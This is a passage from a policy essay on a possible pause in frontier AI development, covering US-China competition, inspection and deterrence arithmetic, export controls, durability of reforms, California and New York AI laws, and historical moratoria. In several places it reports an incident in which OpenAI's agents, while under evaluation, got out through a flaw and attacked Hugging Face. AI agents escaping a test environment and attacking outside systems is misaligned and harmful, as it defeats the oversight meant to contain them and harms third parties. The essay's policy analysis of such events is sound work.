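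How fast China would catch up during a pause depends partly on how much its developers gain by distilling American models. Distillation can bring a follower up to the leader's level but not beyond it. If Chinese progress came mostly from distillation, an American pause would shrink the lead, but Chinese developers would slow as they approached the frontier. *America First* raises a similar possibility, that limiting the pace of American laboratories might also slow the development of open models elsewhere.

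American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). If copying explains most of China's progress, China would find it hard to overtake a paused America. If other factors explain most of it, a pause is riskier. Officials can consistently fear that copying will erase the American lead, but to predict that China would pull far ahead, they have to credit Chinese developers with much more research of their own.

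### A pause that starts only when China's does

Congress could instead pass a law that would start a pause once the president certifies that China has begun an equivalent one. If China never agreed, American companies would lose nothing. The law would also give diplomats a definite offer to make and could set a common starting date so that neither country had to go first.

Backers of a conditional pause give up very little until the condition is met, so their support is weak evidence of sincerity. A president who dislikes the pause could refuse to certify that the condition had been met. The two sides would also have to agree on what "equivalent" means. If both froze AI development at current levels, China would stay in second place, and *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI. A shared ceiling at the present American level would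 be easier for China to accept, because its developers could keep working until they reached it. But it would eliminate the American lead, which many in Congress would find unacceptable.

Lifland wants the United States to move first by pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. The plan would give up some of the American lead to make the offer more believable. Its weakness is that someone in Washington would have to declare the talks a failure, and Chinese negotiators would gain by prolonging them.

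A real halt might persuade China more than another essay would. Chinese experts told Global Times in September that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing down share the aim of containing China, and Qi described Amodei's letter as an effort to protect the American lead. Amodei gives them some grounds for suspicion. In November he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants coordination with China alongside export controls.

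### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. In March 1958, having just finished a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop if the others did. The Americans and British went on testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations were to begin in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. Both sides then hurried to finish as many tests as they could.

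The moratorium nearly failed in its first week. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower declared that this freed the United States from its promise but that the country would hold off testing for now. The Soviet Union then stopped testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the formal American commitment lapse and promised only to give notice before resuming, while Nikita Khrushchev promised not to test unless the Western powers did. For the next 20 months the three countries refrained from testing on the basis of these statements alone. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

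The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing its decision. It had been secretly preparing tests while its diplomats negotiated. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

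The episode is good evidence that rivals can pause through matching announcements, even when they are deeply hostile, and that a pause can survive an early violation if the other side chooses to be patient. It also shows that such a pause does little to stop a government from preparing to end it. During an AI pause, a country could stockpile chips, collect data and design its next model, then restart well ahead of a rival that had kept to the spirit of the pause.

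The comparison with nuclear testing is weakest on detection. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and, in the open air, scatters radioactive dust that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. Experts from both sides agreed in 1958 that a worldwide network of control posts could detect fairly small tests, but American scientists soon concluded that underground tests would be harder to identify than they had thought. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Training an AI model is more like an underground test, because an outside observer sees only a large building using a lot of electricity.

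### An agreement with inspection

A bilateral agreement would specify what both sides must stop and let each check the other. It doesn't need perfect inspectors. Let G be what a government gains by cheating undetected and L what it loses if caught, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings on average (1 − p) × G − p × L, which is zero or less when p is at least G/(G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%, so inspectors who missed nearly three violations in four could still make cheating worse on average than complying.

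These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If a government thought secret AI development would bring lasting military dominance, worth 270 on the same scale, inspectors would have to catch 90% of violations to deter it. The threat of punishment also has to be believable. If the other side punishes only half the violations it detects, and the cheater keeps its gain the rest of the time, a detected cheater loses 10 on average instead of 30, and the original threshold doubles from 25% to 50%.

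Inspectors must also detect cheating before it succeeds. If they have a 5% chance each month of finding a secret project, they have a 26% chance of finding it within six months, which is just enough to deter cheating in the first example. If AI-assisted research lets the project succeed in two months, the chance of finding it in time falls to about 10%. The agreement would therefore be easier to enforce before AI research becomes largely automated than afterward.

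A government also gains less from cheating if it fears losing control of the AI it secretly builds. If leaders in both countries believed the warnings about catastrophe, they would need less inspection. Scientific exchanges about failures such as the Hugging Face intrusion could therefore support an agreement even if they did not cover inspection.

Several measures could raise the chance of detection:

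- Few companies make advanced AI chips, so both governments could register the chips at the factory and require owners to account for them.
- Satellites can find large data centers, and records of electricity use can show when they are busy.
- Inspectors could visit without notice, or seal meters into the equipment that report when thousands of chips are working together as they do in training.
- A secret project would need many skilled staff, and each government could offer protection and money to any of them who reported it.

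No two rival countries have yet shown that these measures work together. Training a model and serving millions of customers both keep thousands of chips busy, and a meter that told them apart without revealing trade secrets would need both sides' trust. China could make its own chips and leave them off the register. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because a small team can develop some of them with ordinary amounts of computing power. A false alarm could end the agreement if the accused country refused to open a military site to disprove it.

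The United States and China would both have to accept inspections. Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, so Congress would hesitate to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI. Inspectors from a third country, or meters that report only whether a limit has been exceeded, might make inspections easier to accept.

An article in Lawfare proposes getting around the problem of secret development by merging leading American and Chinese laboratories. The joint laboratory would be the best in the world, so both countries would know they had access to the frontier. This would reduce the fear of falling behind, but either country could use what its scientists learned there to build something better at home. The joint laboratory would also have to stay at the frontier to be worth joining, which would be hard to reconcile with a pause.

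### Export controls that lengthen the lead

The United States could also try to gain time by slowing China down. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks to their own innovation and to American export controls. These controls became stricter on 16 November, when the Commerce Department restricted chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. On 20 November, Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

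Controls rebuild a lead slowly. Suppose they hold Chinese progress to 80% of the American pace. During a three-month American pause, China would gain 2.4 months instead of three. Afterward the United States would regain a fifth of a month every month, so it would need a year to restore its former lead. It could therefore pause for three months about once every 15 months and still recover its lead each time. That is useful for responding to incidents but far short of the years that Lifland wants.

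Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They may be right about the long run, but a short pause only requires the controls to delay that spread. Bessent noted that China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If that industry catches up, the controls will become ineffective and the United States will know less about how many chips China has, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

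Controls also damage trust. Xinhua reported in September that China's commerce ministry said American accusations of distillation proved that Washington wants a "computing power monopoly". American negotiators could offer to relax some controls in return for inspection. The controls lengthen the American lead, so the trade makes sense only if the inspection works.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

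Beijing harshly criticizes American policy but also asks for talks. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge that Chinese companies had distilled American models and called threats of sanctions "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). News reports shortened this to "AI hegemonism" (including The Express Tribune's *China says US threatens AI firms over alleged model copying*, 2026). The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it ended by asking Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI and work with China on governing it.

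Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". The two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

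The channel is the most relevant result for a pause, because governments that can't report an accident to each other are unlikely to accept inspections. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the Hugging Face intrusion would have qualified for an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could eventually give both countries a common test on which to base a ceiling.

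*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. Xi's statements weaken the claim that China would never discuss a pause, but they don't show that it would accept one, and he risks little by calling for coordination while Trump is refusing it.

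Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They could ask their officials to define a reportable incident, name the people who will staff the channel, and run a drill. Neither country would have to slow down or reveal a model to do this, and a failed drill would be an early sign that inspection is still a long way off.

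## Making restrictions outlast the government that passed them

Whatever Washington and Beijing agree, an American pause of a year or two would have to survive at least one election, and quite possibly a recession or an alarming new Chinese model. If companies expect Congress to give way, they will spend the pause preparing to restart. Other countries will have little reason to rely on an American promise that the next president may drop.

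### Why a government gains by ending a pause early

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) explains why a government can sincerely promise a policy and later have good reason to abandon it. Their example is a flood plain, where it is best if nobody builds. Once people have built houses there, the government will protect them with dams and levees, whatever it said beforehand. People foresee this, so they build. A law against building would have spared everyone the expense. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

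In the simplest version of their model, people make a decision in the first period that depends on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, that decision is fixed, so a government that does what is best at that moment ignores how its policy influenced people earlier. The best plan takes that influence into account. The two approaches produce the same policy only if people don't look ahead or if their earlier decisions make no difference to the result.

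Data centers could create the same problem as houses on a flood plain. Suppose Congress announces a two-year pause, and the second year would reduce the danger by an amount worth 50 to the public. If companies believe the announcement, they cancel building projects and move their researchers to other work, and the second year costs the country 30. If they doubt it, they keep building, and a year later idle data centers and unpaid loans raise the cost of the second year to 70. Congress then does better by ending the pause, and companies that can predict this have a reason to keep building. A pause that also stopped them from adding computing power would work like a law against building on the flood plain.

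Nobody in this example is weak or shortsighted. Kydland and Prescott assumed a government that shares its citizens' goals and knows what its policies will do. Governments don't know what their AI policies will do, which is the best argument against binding Congress too tightly. Researchers might learn after six months that the danger was smaller than they thought, and a rigid law would continue the pause needlessly. A law could partly address this by allowing the pause to end early because of evidence about safety, but not because of cost.

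North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that a ruler can make promises believable by building a reputation for keeping them or by accepting institutions that make them hard to break. They found that reputation alone seldom worked, because a king who might lose a war cared more about getting money now than about being able to borrow later. In 1604–05 the English Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for a year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented the wealthy people who lent the money, to change its agreements. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years.

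Other scholars doubt that the new institutions deserve so much credit. Sussman and Yafeh's *Constitutions and Commitment* found that the extra interest lenders demanded on British debt stayed high for decades after the revolution and even increased. Stasavage's *Credible commitment* argues that giving more bodies a veto makes promises more credible on average, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. If Sussman and Yafeh are right, even a good institution may need decades to earn trust, which is too long for a pause on frontier AI.

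The English case still suggests who should be able to refuse an early end to a pause. Parliament was a useful check because its members would have lost money if the Crown defaulted. AI companies would instead gain if the government broke its promise to maintain a pause, so the power to refuse should belong to the people who would bear the danger, or to officials who answer to them.

### Reforms that last and reforms that unravel

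*Reforms at Risk*, by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, compares what happened to American reforms in taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields after they passed. He summarized the results on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Reforms tend to last when they create groups with a stake in them, when people or firms make investments they would lose if the reform were repealed, and when opponents lose the institutions they relied on.

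Airline deregulation had all of these advantages. In 1978 Congress set a date for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which George Stigler had accused of keeping new airlines out. Airlines then rebuilt their networks around hubs, and new low-fare carriers had strong reason to oppose a return to regulation. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that it left the rules for passing tax bills unchanged. Lobbyists went back to the same committees, and loopholes returned.

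Passing a law by a large majority doesn't guarantee that it will last. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add drug coverage to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged richer beneficiaries up to $800 more. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Congress repealed the law about a year later, even though poorer beneficiaries stood to gain the most from it. Patashnik also gives little weight to polls taken when a law passes, since most people haven't yet seen what it does.

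Patashnik cites research on federal programs that found a 4 to 5% chance each year, during the first decade, that a program would end or change substantially. That compounds to 34 to 40% over ten years. Most of these programs spend money on people who want the spending to continue, so a restriction would probably be less durable. Patashnik also reports that later Congresses are more likely to repeal a law that only one party supported. If Democrats managed to pass a pause alone in 2027, it would face that higher risk of repeal.

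A pause also has the features that Patashnik associates with failure. Its costs fall on a few rich companies, while its benefits are spread over everyone and are hard to see, because nobody can point to a catastrophe that didn't happen. Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents of the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis to call them unnecessary once markets recovered. If Congress passed a pause because of the Hugging Face intrusion, opponents would likewise cite a year without another incident as evidence that the pause was unnecessary, even if the pause were the reason.

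A licensing system would create more defenders than a halt would. Auditors, insurers and makers of monitoring equipment would earn money from it, and a developer that had spent two years getting approved would lose its advantage if Congress dropped the licensing requirement. During a halt, the most profitable investment is a stock of chips to use when it ends, so companies that made that investment would gain from repeal.

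Groups that profit from a restriction help it last, but they can also turn it into regulatory capture. Auditors would defend a useless audit as energetically as a useful one, and approved developers would like the rules to stay hard for newcomers. Designers who want a restriction to last have to accept that somebody will profit from it, and should try to make those profits depend on finding real problems. One way would be to pay testers a bonus for each serious flaw that others confirm.

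### A revoked order and the laws that remain

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI shows how little protection a restriction has when one person can cancel it. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their plans and safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No company had built its business around the reports, so none had a reason to defend the requirement.

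Parts of the order survived in a government institute and in state law. The AI Safety Institute stayed open, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, California legislators used the order's computing threshold in SB 1047 and then in SB 53, which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's RAISE Act followed the same approach. A governor can't revoke these statutes alone, although Congress could still override them.

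| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Assess whether a model could cause mass harm, guard against it and be able to shut it down | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; protect whistleblowers | Register, publish a safety framework and file quarterly risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
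| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for a repeat | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for a repeat |
| Position in December 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Enforcement starts in January 2027 |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Eight of the state's members of Congress also opposed it, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Anthropic first asked for changes, then wrote in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a "false sense of security". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz didn't believe this was his real reason, since a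 bill that also covered small models would have had even less chance of being signed.

Newsom also said he vetoed SB 1047 because it wasn't based on evidence about how AI was developing. He appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, based SB 53 on their advice. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the new bill as narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch". Newsom could therefore sign it without admitting that his veto had been a mistake.

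Industry resistance to the bill weakened as Wiener removed its stricter requirements. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that OpenAI's complaint about stifling innovation looked weak once he had dropped the audits and limited the bill to the biggest companies. Late amendments listed by the California Legislature also cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and no longer required companies to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. According to the California Senate, Wiener's office described the bill as writing into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to do. The companies were therefore giving up very little by accepting it.

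New York's legislature passed a stronger RAISE Act in June 2025, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53 by removing the prohibition and cutting the fines by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support and asked for a federal law. Once California had a statute, a similar one in New York added little to what the companies had to do, and two matching laws were easier to comply with than two different ones.

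### Passing a small law first and strengthening it later

Supporters of SB 53 hoped it would produce evidence for stronger laws. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. Disclosure lets officials learn before they decide. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

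SB 53's first serious test went badly. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state emergency official said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law requires reports only for a short list of harms outside evaluations, and the agents were being evaluated at the time. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

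Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the original bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Both claims are plausible, but Wiener was running for Congress on his record, and a yearly audit might well have missed the flaw that let the agents out. The two-year estimate fits the dates, since SB 1047's audits would have begun in January 2026 and a California bill passed in 2027 normally takes effect in January 2028.

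Events after the hearing are better evidence for starting small. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop new safety rules. Two months later he released recommendations that include independent testing throughout a model's development, a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) adds that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation.

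On 7 December California legislators introduced bills to carry this out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarizes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. SB 27 goes further. It would limit the share of computing power that companies may spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model in that work. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. Several OpenAI employees welcomed AB 1, some of them along with SB 27, but none of the three bills has had a vote.

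The Hugging Face intrusion probably did more than SB 53 to bring about these bills. But SB 53 gave legislators a text to amend, an official to question in public and a gap that anyone could understand. It also left them wanting stronger rules, although critics of weak laws often fear that such laws will satisfy legislators. On this evidence, a small first law can lead to a stronger one if the public sees something go wrong. It would help much less if the first serious accident were so catastrophic that there was no chance to strengthen the law afterwards.

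Fast progress is the strongest objection to this approach. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, in which case a law that takes effect in January 2028 would come too late. California can put a law into force immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. SB 53 would also be slow to update. According to the California Assembly, the state's technology department can advise on which developers the law should cover, but changing which ones it covers takes another bill.

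Waiting for a strong law isn't obviously faster, because agencies take time to build. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that Governor Hochul had announced the office's first full-time hire on 21 September, nine months after she signed the RAISE Act. A state that had waited for a perfect bill would have had nobody to enforce it when it passed. The most sensible compromise is a small law with stronger parts already written, which take effect after a specific event, such as a model passing a published test of automated research. Legislators would then debate the trigger while they still had time to think.

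### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Research in part of biology has twice stopped because it might be dangerous. Scientists proposed the first halt themselves. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumor virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacterium might spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading scientists, writing for a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to postpone similar experiments.

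The request covered only adding genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance to bacteria that didn't have them naturally, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories advised only caution about other animal DNA. They had no legal power, but they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the technique, so they were plainly giving up work of their own.

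About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions that increased with the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that its grantees had to follow.

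No scientist is known to have broken the moratorium, but in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that they had broken the guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it. They said they had destroyed the results. The guidelines did not bind companies, although most said they would follow them.

Scientists accepted the arrangement sooner than the public did. Asilomar's organizers had invited few outsiders and left weapons and ethics largely off the agenda. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The council appointed a board of ordinary residents, who spent months questioning experts and then recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977. From the late 1970s the NIH relaxed its rules as experiments suggested the danger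 was smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared.

### The pause on gain-of-function funding

In the second case, the government initiated the pause. Gain-of-function research alters viruses to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox, many scientists argued that such work could start a pandemic. On 17 October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

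The pause first affected 21 projects. The NIH later exempted 10 of them, including work on MERS that researchers needed to develop treatments. An advisory board spent a year and a half on the question, and the NIH commissioned a risk assessment of about a thousand pages to inform the board. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a panel to review the riskiest proposals before the department funded them.

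Researchers had little opportunity to disobey, since the government withheld the money. The disputes were about what the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover experiments on altered bat coronaviruses that the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance was funding in Wuhan, but it required EcoHealth to report any virus that grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied.

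The three-year pause never gained the acceptance that the recombinant DNA rules eventually did. Virologists complained that its definition covered harmless work, while critics complained that the panel in the review system that followed met in secret and examined only a handful of projects. The argument became much angrier after the COVID-19 pandemic, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

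### Where the comparison with AI fails

Both cases show that valuable research can be paused, at least when the pause is narrow and someone is preparing rules for the restart. But neither group of biologists had much money at stake. Genentech, the first major company to use recombinant DNA, was founded in April 1976, more than a year after the Asilomar meeting agreed that most experiments could resume. By contrast, AI companies had trillions of dollars of market value at stake before anyone asked them to stop.

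The NIH could also take away the grant that paid for a biologist's laboratory if the biologist ignored it. No agency has that power over frontier AI companies, which get their money from customers and investors. The gain-of-function pause did not cover privately funded work, so a pause on frontier AI that relied on federal money in the same way would stop almost nothing.

Biologists working with recombinant DNA could make their experiments safer by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how to build a frontier model that is useful yet reliably unable to act outside a test. The recombinant DNA rules lasted partly because they could be relaxed every few years as the work proved safer than expected. If more capable models turn out to be more dangerous, AI rules would have to become stricter while AI companies grew richer.

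Even in biology, a voluntary pause did not stop a determined rival from preparing in secret, just as the nuclear test moratorium had not. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while it was building a secret program to use the new techniques in weapons.

An AI pause is easier to enforce against domestic companies than a comparable pause in biology would be, provided the government is willing to accept the drawbacks. Training a frontier model takes a huge data center, whereas a few people with ordinary laboratory equipment could splice DNA in 1974.

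### What the markets did in September

An early sign of that cost came on Monday 14 September, when global markets dipped after the heads of four leading American AI companies endorsed a slowdown over the weekend. Olson attributes the dip to worry that a slowdown would hurt economies around the world, since AI was one of the few reliable sources of growth that year.

A one-day dip is weak evidence of how much a pause would cost, because it also depends on how likely investors thought a pause was. If they saw a 5% chance of a pause that would cut share prices by 20%, prices should fall by only 1%. They would fall the rest of the way as a pause became nearly certain. A small dip after a vague proposal could therefore be followed by a very large one on the day Congress votes.

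The losses would also reach people who have never used a frontier model, because pension funds and savers own shares in the companies that make chips and build data centers. Savers would see the losses in their accounts immediately but would not see the reduction in danger. A president who inherited the pause could quickly raise share prices by announcing its end, and could blame a predecessor for the earlier losses.

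Some companies would press for exceptions even if they supported the pause. Olson notes that many American businesses use cheap open-weight models from China and might revolt if the government restricted them. Introducing a pause gradually would spread the losses and give investors time to adjust. But it would also give opponents more time to organize while the losses were growing and the benefits had not begun. Announcing the full schedule at the start would reduce uncertainty, and having the first limits take effect soon would make use of the early months.

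### Signs that a restriction is eroding

A government that no longer wants a restriction rarely needs to repeal it. It can leave the law in place and stop enforcing it, which attracts less attention and lets everyone keep claiming to support it.

Waivers are often the first sign that a restriction is weakening. The NIH exempted nearly half of the projects that its gain-of-function pause had stopped, and some of the exemptions were sensible. The number of waivers matters less than what each one allows. If a regulator exempts one training run out of twenty, but that run uses half of the industry's computing power, the waiver halves the restriction's coverage. Waivers without published reasons, or several in a row for the same company, deserve the most suspicion.

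Unfilled posts are harder to interpret, because new offices start slowly. New York opened its registration portal in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, so its office seems to be growing. Technical jobs that stayed empty after companies began filing reports would be more worrying. Vacancies can also stop a commission from working. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members to open an investigation, and it has several times gone months with fewer than four.

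An agency's budget can become less adequate even if it isn't cut. An agency with $100 million a year to examine 10 frontier models can spend $10 million on each. If there are 25 models two years later and the budget is the same, it can spend only $4 million on each, and the models will probably be harder to test. Observers should therefore compare the budget with the number and size of the models rather than with last year's budget.

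Missed reports are the easiest warning sign to check, but only if the law says when a report is due. Under SB 53, a company with no incident to report sends nothing, and so does a company hiding one, which is partly why Bauer-Kahan couldn't tell whether anyone was complying. The RAISE Act avoids this problem by requiring companies to file an assessment every quarter, even if they had no incidents. If New York publishes a list of who has filed, anyone will be able to see when a company first misses a report.
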